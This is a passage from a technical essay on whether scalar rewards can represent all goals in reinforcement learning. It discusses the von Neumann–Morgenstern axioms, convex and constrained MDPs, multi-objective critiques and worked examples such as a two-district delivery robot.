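If the reward is the plain negative gradient, the reading that vindicates scalar reward works only if the agent treats the current table of rewards as permanent and ignores its own influence on later tables. It can still plan as far ahead as it likes among the states. An agent that maximised the expected sum of all the rewards it receives would fit Sutton's wording better, and in the example it would stop at 0.65.

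## Which preferences a scalar reward can represent

An agent that maximises the plain changing reward over the long run can miss the designer's goal. That might only mean that the designer chose the wrong reward, since a reward that included $f$ did better. Bowling and colleagues consider all rewards at once by starting from preferences and proving which ones the expected sum of a reward can represent.

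### Goals as rankings of histories

A *history* is a finite record of what the agent observed and did at each step. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. It ranks distributions because the agent and its environment may both behave randomly, so one policy can lead to many histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its distribution always ranks at least as high. The environment limits which distributions the agent can bring about, but it isn't part of the definition of a goal.

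A reward represents a goal if expected total reward ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. This is stricter than specification, defined earlier, which concerns only the best policies. Bowling and colleagues also let the discount $\gamma(t)$ depend on the transition $t$ (the latest observation and action), so that their result covers discounted, average and episodic rewards.

They list five axioms. In what follows, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are distributions over histories.

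- *Completeness*: of any two distributions, one ranks at least as high as the other. A tie is allowed, but having no view is not.
- *Transitivity*: if $X$ ranks at least as high as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as high as $Z$, then $X$ ranks at least as high as $Z$.
- *Independence*: mixing $X$ and $Y$ with the same $Z$ in the same proportion never changes their order.
- *Continuity*: if $Y$ ranks between $X$ and $Z$, some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ ties with $Y$.
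- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same transition $t$ in front of $X$ and $Y$ multiplies the strength of the preference between them by $\gamma(t)$.

In their example of independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) likens the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, because what both lotteries share drops out of the comparison. Continuity excludes lexicographic goals, in which no amount of a lesser good makes up for any loss of a greater one.

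The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that a ranking satisfies them exactly when it has a *utility function*. A utility function assigns each history $h$ a number $u(h)$ so that the higher-ranked distribution always has the higher expected utility.

With a utility function, temporal γ-indifference becomes an equation:

$$u(t\cdot X)-u(t\cdot Y)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(X)-u(Y)\big),$$

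where $t\cdot X$ means that $t$ happens first and $X$ follows. Now let $Y$ be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of $t$ alone. For a single history $h$ in place of $X$, the equation reads

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the usual recursion for a discounted sum of rewards. By the *Markov Reward Theorem*, a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward $r(t)$ that depends only on the latest transition represents it in this way.

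### A reward that remembers the whole history

If a goal satisfies only the first four axioms, a scalar reward can still represent it, provided the reward may depend on the past. Suppose the history so far is $h$ and the next transition is $t$. The reward is the resulting change in utility:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

Over a run, these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that their version of the reward hypothesis then holds trivially, but that the reward may require a complete memory of the past, and a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it.

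The reward at the end of the previous section, which equals minus the increase in $k f(\bar d^k)$, has this form if $\bar d^k$ is the share of actions in the run itself. In the two-action problem, the one-step histories A and B are equally bad. Adding an A to the front of each gives AA and AB, and AB is better. The strength of the preference has gone from zero to positive, which temporal γ-indifference rules out for every value of $\gamma$. So no reward for the latest action alone can represent this goal, but a reward with a memory can.

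Either the agent or the designer must keep that memory. Bowling and colleagues call a goal *subjective* if the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and *objective* if a designer with a separate stream of observations supplies it. In the objective case, the axioms apply to the designer's preferences over the designer's own histories, which can contain more than the agent sees, such as the state of a small machine that tracks past events. The theorem therefore allows an outside party to keep a record and send the agent one number at a time, much as a cost player does.

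### A tie that independence preserves and a convex goal breaks

Independence fails because a convex MDP scores the occupancy averaged over all possible runs. In the two-action problem, one policy always plays A, another always plays B, and a third tosses a fair coin before the first step and repeats the chosen action forever. Their expected occupancies score 1, 1 and 1/2, where lower is better.

"Always A" and "always B" tie, so by independence they must still tie after each is mixed half and half with "always B". The first mixture is the coin-tossing policy and the second is still "always B", but under the goal the coin-tossing policy is strictly better.

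The expected utility of the coin-tossing policy is halfway between those of "always A" and "always B", so if those two are equal, it must equal them. This holds whatever number each history receives, so neither a reward that depends on the whole history nor an enlarged state makes a difference. A scalar reward also can't make the coin-tossing policy the only optimal one, because if it had the highest possible return, "always A" and "always B" would have it too.

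Any goal that assigns a score to every distribution satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of completeness and transitivity, and it also satisfies continuity if $f$ has no jumps. A curved $f$ violates the remaining axiom, independence, unless the curve only rescales an ordinary return and leaves the ranking unchanged.

A reward can sometimes lead an agent to a goal that it can't represent. Suppose runs last ten steps and the designer scores each run by how close its own share of A is to one half. Every optimal policy then plays A exactly five times per run, which also makes the expected share one half. This history-dependent reward therefore specifies the goal in the sense used earlier, but it ranks other policies differently. Tossing a fair coin at every step, for instance, is optimal for the convex goal but not for this reward. If runs last only one step, no reward specifies the goal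 even in this sense. The convex goal then requires a fair coin toss, while every possible reward is higher for A, higher for B or equal for both.

### Constrained goals

Constraints on expected returns lead to the same conflict. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent chooses action L or R at each of two steps, which gives four possible histories. The agent should maximise the expected value of $r_1$ while keeping the expected value of $r_2$ at zero or above.

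| History | Total $r_1$ | Total $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even mixture of RL and RR has an expected $r_2$ of 0, so it is permitted and ranks above LL, which is not. If LL and this mixture are each mixed equally with RR, both results are permitted, but the one containing LL has an expected $r_1$ of 1/2 and the other only 1/4. The one containing LL therefore ranks higher, and this reversal violates independence.

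Bowling and colleagues use the same table to argue that constraints break continuity. They treat RR as violating the constraint although its $r_2$ is 1, so their example doesn't work as printed, but their conclusion is correct. The even mixture of RL and RR ranks above RR, which ranks above LL. Adding any amount of LL to that mixture makes it violate the constraint and drop below RR, so no proportion of LL makes it tie with RR.

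They conclude that constrained MDPs don't always fit their notion of goals and purposes. More generally, they accept that formalisms with several rewards can express more than a single reward can, but reply that this extra expressive power requires violating at least one axiom. How serious that violation is depends on whether a reasonable goal has to satisfy the axioms.

### Does a rational goal have to satisfy independence?

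Bowling and colleagues note that independence has been controversial since it was introduced. They defend it using *sequential consistency*, a weaker condition that they find much harder to reject. Under this condition, if one continuation of a history is better than another when that history is certain, it should also be better when the history is only one of several that might have occurred. What an agent should do now therefore shouldn't depend on pasts that didn't happen. Independence implies sequential consistency, which constrained MDPs violate.

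The two-action goal violates it too. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land, then acts for ten steps, and always plays B on tails. If it always plays A on heads, the overall expected share of A is 1/2 and the score is 1/2. If it alternates on heads, the share is 1/4 and the score is 5/8. Lower scores are better, so always playing A on heads is better than alternating. But if heads had been certain all along, always playing A would score 1 and alternating would score 1/2, so alternating would be better. The best response to heads therefore depends on what the agent would have done on tails.

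Violating independence looks like a defect in an agent trying to get something done, but less so when the goal concerns how outcomes are distributed. If a scheduler has one slot and two users who need it equally, a fair draw seems better than always favouring one user, even though one user gets nothing either way. The draw is fair because the user who lost might have won. A defender of independence could reply that the history should record how the scheduler made the decision. That restores the axiom, but only by putting into the outcomes a fact about probabilities that the convex goal gets from $d$.

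In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) keeps the independence axiom but limits where it applies. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for the entropy of the agent's choice in each state, which makes the value of a state higher than the average value of the actions chosen there. Pitis observes that this violates independence wherever the agent has a choice, and so proposes separating chance from choice and applying independence only when nature draws one of several deterministic plans. Pitis adds conditions on how an agent chooses, including that the relative probability of two actions shouldn't depend on which other actions are available. Together the axioms yield the entropy bonus, which Pitis interprets as the value of being able to choose. Pitis acknowledges that one of the added conditions, which ties an action's probability to the value lost by removing it, is a strong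 assumption.

Convex goals can still violate the narrower axiom, because a convex MDP gives a mixture of plans the same score whether nature or the agent tosses the coin. If nature tosses the coin that picks between "always A" and "always B", the expected occupancy is still the even mixture, which scores 1/2, although both plans score 1.

### Ranking policies directly

A designer may want certain policies without thinking about histories. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), study this case through a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to carry out a task. They separate what the task is from which signal conveys it to Bob, and treat reward only as the signal. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies or a partial ordering of fixed-length trajectories. For each kind, they prove that in some environment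 there is a task that no Markov reward can express.

In their main example, the environment has two states and two actions, and Bob should take a different action in each state. Two deterministic policies do this. If a reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that take the same action in both states are optimal too. For a similar reason, no reward can represent the task of always walking in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. In another example, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches, so no reward can separate them.

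Bowling and colleagues argue that no goal can rank one policy above another if the two differ only in what they do in an unreachable state, because both produce the same histories. The task of taking opposite actions is a valid ranking of histories, but it violates temporal γ-indifference because the better action now depends on the previous action. Adding a memory of that action to the state removes the violation.

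A convex goal can also express the opposite-actions task among deterministic policies. Suppose Bob alternates between the two states whatever he does, and let $f$ be the squared difference between the share of time steps in which he takes action 1 in the first state and the share in which he takes action 2 in the second. Both acceptable policies score 0 and both unacceptable ones score 1/4. But a policy that tosses a fair coin in each state also scores 0, even though it often repeats an action, because $f$ depends only on averages.

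Abel and colleagues show that a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists for a given environment and task, and construct one if it does. They tested 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies per setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. The failures are therefore not confined to contrived examples, though random sets of policies are probably less orderly than the tasks people want done.

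They consider only deterministic policies, so their results have little bearing on mixtures. In the two-action problem, the only deterministic policies are "always A" and "always B", which tie. A reward of 1 for both actions reproduces that ranking, so the goal is expressible by this test.

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective, with randomised policies included. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. Functions of the occupancy measure can produce every ranking that Markov rewards can, and some that Markov rewards cannot. Subramani and colleagues identify convex MDPs as the special case in which the function must be convex. Convex MDPs can also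 express everything that Markov rewards can, and the two-action goal shows that they can express more.

Functions of occupancy are also strictly more expressive than utilities of whole trajectories, which correspond to the history-dependent rewards described above. For example, a function of occupancy can express the goal of making some trajectory happen with a probability of at least one half, with no credit for going higher. A trajectory utility can't, because if it favours the trajectory at all, it favours making it as likely as possible. Subramani and colleagues note that if only finitely many trajectories are possible, every ranking of their distributions that no trajectory utility can produce violates the continuity or independence axiom. They ask whether there is much to gain from more expressive formalisms if preferences ought to satisfy both axioms.

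The ordering also depends on Subramani and colleagues' restriction to stationary policies. In a known environment, the occupancy of a stationary policy determines the whole distribution of trajectories. This no longer holds once policies can use memory. A utility of trajectories can distinguish alternating between A and B from tossing one coin at the start and always repeating the result, but a function of long-run occupancy can't. Neither formalism can then express every preference the other can, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that functions of occupancy no longer rank near the top.

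### Biological goals

Other critics argue that living things have goals that violate the axioms. Hamidi and Deacon accept the theorem and don't dispute the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but use the axioms to identify where biological goals differ from those the hypothesis covers (*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, 2025, revised 2026).

They distinguish an organism's ultimate goal, to survive and replicate, from the goals that serve it, such as regulating temperature or acidity. They argue that the ultimate goal violates completeness. Evolution produces organisms suited to different niches, like grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. An organism only has to meet the threshold for survival, and there is no complete ranking of the ways to meet it.

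The argument about grass and grasshoppers seems the weaker of the two. No scale ranks one against the other, which shows that evolution has no overall objective. But a grasshopper never has to compare its life with that of grass, so its own preferences could still be complete.

Their argument about independence is closer to the problem of convex goals. They concede that having several drives doesn't rule out scalar reward, because a fixed function can combine the drives into one number. The argument depends instead on bodily variables having lethal limits, which make a drive work more like a constraint than a quantity to maximise. Gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget is then a constrained MDP, which can violate independence as the example with L and R does.

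A limit violates independence only if it applies to an average over possible runs. A lethal limit seems to apply to each life separately, since an animal that starves gains nothing from being well fed on average across possible runs. A utility function can assign a very low value to every history that includes starvation and still satisfy independence. A budget for the probability of death does limit an average, so the argument works for that budget but not for lethal limits in general.

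### Where the violation goes when the reward changes

Within one round of the game, a learner with a changing reward satisfies all five axioms, because it has a fixed reward table and maximises an expected sum, as the theorem requires. But its preferences in that round are not the designer's.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over policies to its meaning. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing until one knows which policies it favours. By that standard, none of the cost tables in the five rounds worked through earlier represents a preference for using A and B equally.

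One could instead treat the whole sequence of tables as a single reward that depends on history. Whether this works depends on the cost player's input. If the cost player sets rewards by counting the actions that occurred, those rewards are a function of the history, and the preferences represented by their expected sum satisfy independence. The convex goal violates independence, so the sum must represent some other goal, such as the one the far-sighted agent was pursuing when it settled at 0.65 instead of 0.8.

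The cost player in the algorithm of Zahavy and colleagues instead receives the occupancy of each policy, which is an average over everything the policy might have done. Suppose the agent tosses its coin once, gets heads and plays A throughout. Its expected occupancy is still the even mixture, so the next costs are $(1,1)$. An agent that always plays A produces an identical history but faces costs of $(2,0)$. The two agents differ only in what would have happened on tails. Independence rules out this dependence on events that didn't occur. Here the dependence is part of the rule that sets the reward, so the cost player now violates independence instead of the learner.

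If the designer counted the agent's policy as part of the history, the costs would again be a function of the history. But so would $f(d)$, and a reward could then represent every goal about occupancies almost by definition.

It doesn't matter which player violates the axiom when the aim is to find a good policy. Abel and colleagues credit Jonathan Sorg with distinguishing two roles of reward, which can define the task or help the agent learn it. The changing reward helps the agent learn, but the designer still has to choose the task. However the reward changes, no one can consistently hold both that rationality requires independence and that using A and B equally on average is a rational goal. Someone who keeps independence as a condition of rationality, and so denies that the goal is rational, can also keep Sutton's hypothesis.

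## What multi-objective critics say, and which objections a changing reward answers

While the axioms concern goals in the abstract, researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning start from a practical problem. A designer often has several rewards already, such as speed, safety and fuel use, and may lose something by combining them before the agent sees them. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton objected that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

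The following example tests most of the dispute and is small enough to work through by hand. A delivery robot serves two districts, north and south, and each day it follows one of three policies.

| Policy | Northern deliveries | Southern deliveries | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The split policy makes only eight deliveries because the robot loses time driving across town. The designer cares about the district with the worse service, so the utility is the smaller of the two numbers.

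### The case for several rewards

Silver and colleagues defend scalar reward partly on the ground that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues agree that it can, but reply that weighted sums miss some trade-offs. Suppose a delivery is worth $w$ in the north and $1-w$ in the south, with $w$ between 0 and 1. The north policy then earns $10w$, the south policy $10(1-w)$ and the split policy 4. Either the north or the south policy always earns at least 5, so no weighting selects the split policy, although it has the highest utility of the three. (Negative weights would select it, but only by penalising deliveries, and a robot that never left its garage would then do better still.)

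No scalar can represent strict priorities. Suppose the designer ranks policies by northern deliveries and uses southern ones only to break ties. This ranking is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose also that the average number of deliveries can take any value in some range. A scalar that matched this ranking would have to score "$x$ northern and 1 southern" above "$x$ northern and 0 southern" for every $x$ in the range, and the intervals between the two scores couldn't overlap for different $x$. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But the range contains more real numbers than there are fractions, so no such scalar exists.

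Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with several rewards can adapt faster. They describe a self-driving car trained on one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designer has to change the reward and the car has to learn again. A car that received the four rewards separately could have learned policies for many different weightings in advance, and could immediately switch to one that suits the new fuel price.

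Finally, they argue that people can inspect separate objectives more easily. An agent that tracks time and collision risk separately can report that turning left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone, while an agent with one reward can report only that turning left had the higher value. Separate objectives could also help an agent notice that it faces an unfamiliar trade-off and defer to a person. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory, where nobody has told the system how to weigh an animal's safety against lost production.

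A defender could reply that an agent with a single reward might develop several rewards internally, much as evolution, which selects for reproduction alone, produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues answer that an artificial agent would have to modify its own structure to do this, and that it would be more practical for designers to build in the objectives from the start. They concede that this is no argument against Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about what is possible in theory. The concession seems right, because their argument supports the practical advantages of multiple objectives but doesn't show that scalar reward could never produce such an agent.

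Some of the critics' biological evidence fits a changing scalar reward. They accept that a region of the prefrontal cortex may encode the value of food, drink and other goods in a common currency, but object that the exchange rate depends on context, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. A cost player changes the exchange rate in much the same way when it raises the weight on a neglected objective.

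### Which combinations a fixed reward can express

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), Skalse and Abate prove a formal version of the point about weighted sums. Suppose a goal ranks policies by their returns under several rewards. If some fixed reward produces the same ranking, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

Policies with the same original returns must tie under the goal, so a reward that represents the goal must also give them equal returns. That reward's return is linear in the occupancy, and a linear function that stays constant whenever the original returns do is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

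The robot's north and south policies both have a utility of 0, so they tie just as "always A" and "always B" did. But an even mixture of them averages five deliveries in each district, for a utility of 5. So no fixed reward can represent the goal, even with negative weights.

The theorem excludes most other familiar goals. Except in degenerate cases, a fixed reward can't represent a lexicographic ranking, the number of returns that reach their thresholds, or the aim of raising one return once another has reached its threshold. With the robot's kind of goal, for example, the case would be degenerate if the same district had the worse service under every policy.

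Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to order the imperfect policies that training does find. An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* considers a weaker requirement, that the reward only has to identify the best policies correctly. Under that requirement, any deterministic stationary policy has a reward that makes it the only optimal policy. If the state includes the time of day, a designer could make the split policy optimal by penalizing the robot whenever it left the split route. But the designer would already have to know the right route, which the robot was supposed to find.

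In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) studies what vector rewards add when the designer sets a minimum for each return and accepts every policy that meets all the minimums. Miura proves that some list of rewards and minimums separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when no unacceptable policy's occupancy is a weighted average of acceptable ones. A single reward with a single minimum works only under the stricter condition that no weighted average of acceptable occupancies equals a weighted average of unacceptable ones.

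Miura uses a task from Abel and colleagues in which Bob has to take a different action in each of two states. Suppose action 1 gives the rewards $(0,0)$, action 2 gives $(1,-1)$, the discount factor is 0.9, and an acceptable policy must have returns of at least 2 and $-8$. Always taking action 2 returns $(10,-10)$ and never taking it returns $(0,0)$, so each policy misses one of the minimums. Policies that take action 2 in only one state have returns between these and meet both minimums. Two rewards can thus express a task that no single reward can. For deterministic policies, a set of rewards and minimums that separates acceptable from unacceptable policies always exists, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancy as an unacceptable one, though it may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

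Vector rewards have limits too. By Miura's condition, no number of them can exclude the coin-tossing policy that also satisfied the convex version of Bob's task, because that policy's occupancy is the average of the two acceptable policies' occupancies.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives axioms for strict priorities. It keeps completeness, transitivity and independence but drops continuity. Hausner proved in 1954 that such preferences still have a utility, but it is a list of numbers compared lexicographically. A further axiom, Safety First, reduces the list to two numbers. It introduces an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it.

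The first number is then minus the probability of that outcome, and the second measures everything else. Suppose the rest of the run has the utility $(v_1,v_2)$. An ordinary event $e$ with reward $r(e)$ and discount $\gamma(e)$ changes it to

$$\big(v_1,\ (1+v_1)\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,v_2\big).$$

The factor $1+v_1$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. A reward of 10 followed by a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe therefore adds 9 to the second number.

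With discounting, lexicographic goals always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, which constrained goals may not. Lexicographic goals also satisfy independence. A defender of Sutton who rejects the goal of using A and B equally because it violates independence therefore cannot reject strict priorities for the same reason, and must also defend continuity. That may be harder for someone who thinks no number of deliveries justifies a risk to life. However, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that goals with no trade-off at all may be uncommon in practice.

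### A good average and a good day

The robot's goal is a convex MDP if the utility applies to average returns, because the smaller of two returns is a concave function of the occupancy. It also has the form that the game needs:

$$\min(J_1,J_2)=\min_{0\le w\le 1}\big(wJ_1+(1-w)J_2\big).$$

The cost player puts all the weight on the district with fewer deliveries so far. Suppose it starts with equal weights and the robot goes north. The next day only southern deliveries count, so the robot goes south. The averages are then equal and the cycle can start again. After every even number of days, the average is $(5,5)$ and the utility is 5, which is higher than the split policy's. After an odd number $k$ of days, the utility is $5-5/k$.

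But on each of those days, one district gets nothing. Whether this matters depends on when the designer applies the utility. Under the *expected-return criterion*, the designer averages the returns over runs and then applies the utility. Under the *per-run criterion*, the designer applies the utility to each run and then averages the results. In the literature, these are SER (scalarised expected return) and ESR (expected scalarised return). If each day is a run, the alternating policy scores 5 under the expected-return criterion and 0 under the per-run criterion, while the split policy scores 4 under both.

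The 2013 survey that Szepesvári discusses, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, has a similar example in which the utility is the product of two returns. One policy has the higher average on both returns, but the product of its returns is zero in every run. The survey recommends the per-run criterion when returns don't accumulate across runs, as in medicine, where each patient goes through treatment once. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) also recommends it for cancer detection. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), most work in the field uses the expected-return criterion, while game theorists mostly use the per-run one. The two criteria give the same result when the utility is linear.

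Some cases fall between a single run and an endless series. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between north and south, and the designer applies the utility to the robot's average over a fixed number of days.

| Days scored together | Expected utility of the coin-tossing robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.77 |
| 16 | 4.02 |
| 100 | 4.60 |

The coin-tossing robot needs 16 days to overtake the split policy. Its shortfall from 5 is roughly $4/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ days. Mutti and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for goals that don't change too sharply with the occupancy. If a policy is optimised for expected occupancy but scored on $n$ episodes, the loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the bound grows with episode length. They are most concerned about $n=1$, as when engineers train a robot in a simulator and then judge it on one real-world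 attempt.

They also compared the two kinds of policy on three small processes, over 1,000 runs each. In the exploration task, with six steps and three states, the policy that was optimal for a single run visited all the states equally often in every run. It used no randomness, but it had to remember where it had been. The policy that was optimal on average randomised in every state and sometimes visited them unevenly. In an imitation task with twelve steps, only the single-run policy matched the expert's visit frequencies exactly in every run.

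Making runs longer does not always remove the difference between scoring the expected occupancy and scoring each run, although Mutti and colleagues suggested that infinitely long runs would. In a counterexample from Santos and colleagues, the agent's first action takes it to one of two states that it can never leave, and the goal is to minimise the sum of squared state shares. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an even choice between the states, the expected occupancy scores 0.415, but each run scores 0.82. Scoring $K$ runs together shrinks this gap in proportion to $1/K$.

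The history-dependent rewards of the previous section can handle the per-run criterion. The version from Mutti and colleagues gives no reward until the last step, when the agent receives the utility of the run. Standard methods can solve the resulting MDP, but each state is a whole history, so the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run. The robot needs much less memory because it can track how many deliveries went to each district and ignore their order. Ten deliveries have 1,024 possible orders but only 11 possible tallies.

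Some memory is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least one half, no fixed reward's return can equal a curved, increasing function of another reward's return on every possible run. The proof doesn't apply if the environment is a tree in which each state reveals the path to it, but such a state in effect stores the history.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object that such a reward is sparse, because the agent learns nothing until the run ends. Rewarding each increase in utility when it happens, as before, avoids this. On a split day, the robot's four northern deliveries then earn nothing and its four southern deliveries earn 1 each, for a total of 4. The north and south policies each total 0, so the split policy is the only optimal one. Their other objection is more persuasive. If the agent already needs the tally of each objective in its state, it is odd to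 insist on giving it only one number as a reward.

The utility can also apply to single steps. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes this as the default in ordinary reinforcement learning and suggests it for penalising dangerous combinations at a given moment. It is useless for the robot because each delivery serves only one district, so the smaller number is always 0.

### Experiments with fixed weights

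Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how many trade-offs weighted sums miss. They used Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or a larger one further away and loses a point for every step. The version they chose has ten trade-offs that no other policy beats on both objectives, and most of them lie in a dent, as the split policy does.

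One treasure-hunting experiment trained an agent separately with each of 11 weightings, for 400,000 steps each, and averaged the results over ten trials. Weighted sums found only 2 of the 10 trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the furthest. Chebyshev scalarisation, which picks the option whose worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest, found 3. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of vector values instead of combining them, found 9. It settled after about 60,000 steps, while the scalarised methods kept improving until about 150,000.

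The ranking changed in a larger environment, Four-Room, where the agent collects objects of three kinds. With 64 weightings, weighted sums found 12 trade-offs and Chebyshev scalarisation found 9 according to the results table, or 14 and 11 according to the text. Pareto Q-learning couldn't run there because the table it stores grows too large. The results are therefore good evidence that weighted sums can miss most of a dented set of trade-offs, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

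These experiments kept every weighting fixed throughout training, so they don't test a changing reward, but we can calculate from their results what alternating would achieve. The two trade-offs that weighted sums found have discounted returns of $(1,-1)$ and $(18.61,-8.64)$ for treasure and time. Using each half the time averages about $(9.8,-4.8)$, which is better on both objectives than $(6.78,-7.46)$, the one trade-off that Pareto Q-learning missed. Under the expected-return criterion, a designer who can alternate loses nothing by never finding that policy, though someone who can send out the submarine only once might still want it.

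### The objections one by one

A changing reward answers the objection for concave utilities under the expected-return criterion. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley claim that an agent whose reward has already been reduced to a scalar can only pursue the per-run criterion. That is true if the reward is the utility of each run, but not if the weights change, because the robot then receives one number per delivery and still reaches an average of $(5,5)$.

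But as with constrained problems, the cost player needs more than that number. It needs either the vector of returns or the occupancy. The robot earns a weighted reward of 5 on the first day whether it goes north or south, so the cost player can't tell from the reward alone which district got the deliveries. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley define a multi-objective agent as one that receives a vector of rewards and a utility function and does the scalarising internally. The robot and the cost player fit this definition if we count them together as one agent. The changing reward therefore refutes their claim about the learner, but it uses the kind of information they want agents to have.

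A designer may also forbid randomising, for instance because people need to predict what the agent will do. This objection is *partly answered*. The robot can alternate between policies on a published timetable, which involves no randomness. But if it has to follow the same one of the three policies every day, the best choice is the split policy. The learner will never find that policy by changing the weights, because in each round it picks a policy that is optimal for some weighting, and the split policy isn't optimal for any.

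A changing reward mostly doesn't answer the objection about non-concave utilities. Suppose the utility is the larger of two numbers, the northern deliveries and twice the southern ones. If the robot starts in the north, the slope of the utility at its average rewards only northern deliveries, so the robot goes north forever and scores 10. Going south would score 20, and a fixed reward for southern deliveries would have achieved that. A utility that counts how many returns reach a threshold is worse, because its slope, and so the reward, is zero at almost every point. The exception is utilities that become concave after rescaling. For example, the product of two positive returns isn't concave, but its logarithm is, and both have the same best policies under the expected-return criterion.

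A changing reward also doesn't answer the objection from lexicographic order, though a fixed reward can answer part of it. If the environment is known and finite, a large enough weight on the first objective selects the right policy. For a robot that puts the north first, any weight above 1 on northern deliveries, with a weight of 1 on southern ones, selects the north policy. But no weight gets the whole ranking right. With a weight of 100, the split policy earns 404, while a mixture that averages 3.999 northern and 6.001 southern deliveries earns about 406. The lexicographic order puts the split policy first because 4 is more than 3.999. A larger weight corrects this comparison, but a mixture whose northern average is closer to 4 then produces the same error.

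Changing the weight from round to round doesn't solve the problem, because the convergence theorem needs a convex function $f$ to minimise, and no real-valued function represents a lexicographic order. Finding the highest possible first return and imposing it as a constraint while maximising the second may also fail. The game's average policy may only approach the constraint, and under a lexicographic order any shortfall matters, however small.

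A changing reward partly answers the objection about changing preferences. If the designer replaces $f$, the cost player can use the new function in the next round, and the bound of Marin Moreno and colleagues covers goals that change between episodes. The learner may still need time to learn a new policy for the new rewards, and Vamplew and colleagues object to this delay. The agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, whose policy takes the multipliers as an input, avoids much of it. That agent comes close to the multi-objective agents that Vamplew and colleagues recommend, because it learns in advance what to do under many weightings.

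But the robot is prepared only for weighted sums. Suppose it has learned the best policy for every weighting, and the designer then switches from the expected-return criterion to the per-run one. The robot has learned policies for going north and for going south, but none for splitting the day between them.

A changing reward does not answer the objection about inspectability. The robot's learner stores values for the current weights, and those values can explain a trip south only by the higher reward there. The useful explanation, that the south has had fewer deliveries so far, is in the cost player's record, which a person can read because it keeps the two districts separate.

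## Who sets the changing reward in practice

In the worked examples, the designer wrote $f$ down exactly and the cost player usually measured the agent's behaviour without error. People who train real systems often have only a rough idea of the goal and must estimate behaviour from samples. Mistakes can therefore enter at several points, and different people are responsible for them.

### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

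*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes between a *fitness function* and a *reward function*. The fitness function scores the agent's whole history and represents what evolution selects for in an animal, or what the designer wants from a machine. The agent learns from the reward function. The best reward function for a given agent leads to the highest expected fitness across the environments it might face, and it need not closely resemble the fitness function.

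Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on an agent that lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and positive rewards when it had just eaten. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised a hungry agent for being thirsty. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

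A fixed reward of 1 for each step without hunger specifies the goal in this experiment, but the agent learns badly from it. So even when a fixed reward can specify the goal, a designer may have good reason to train on a different one. Anyone who saw only the training reward might then mistakenly conclude that the designer cared about water.

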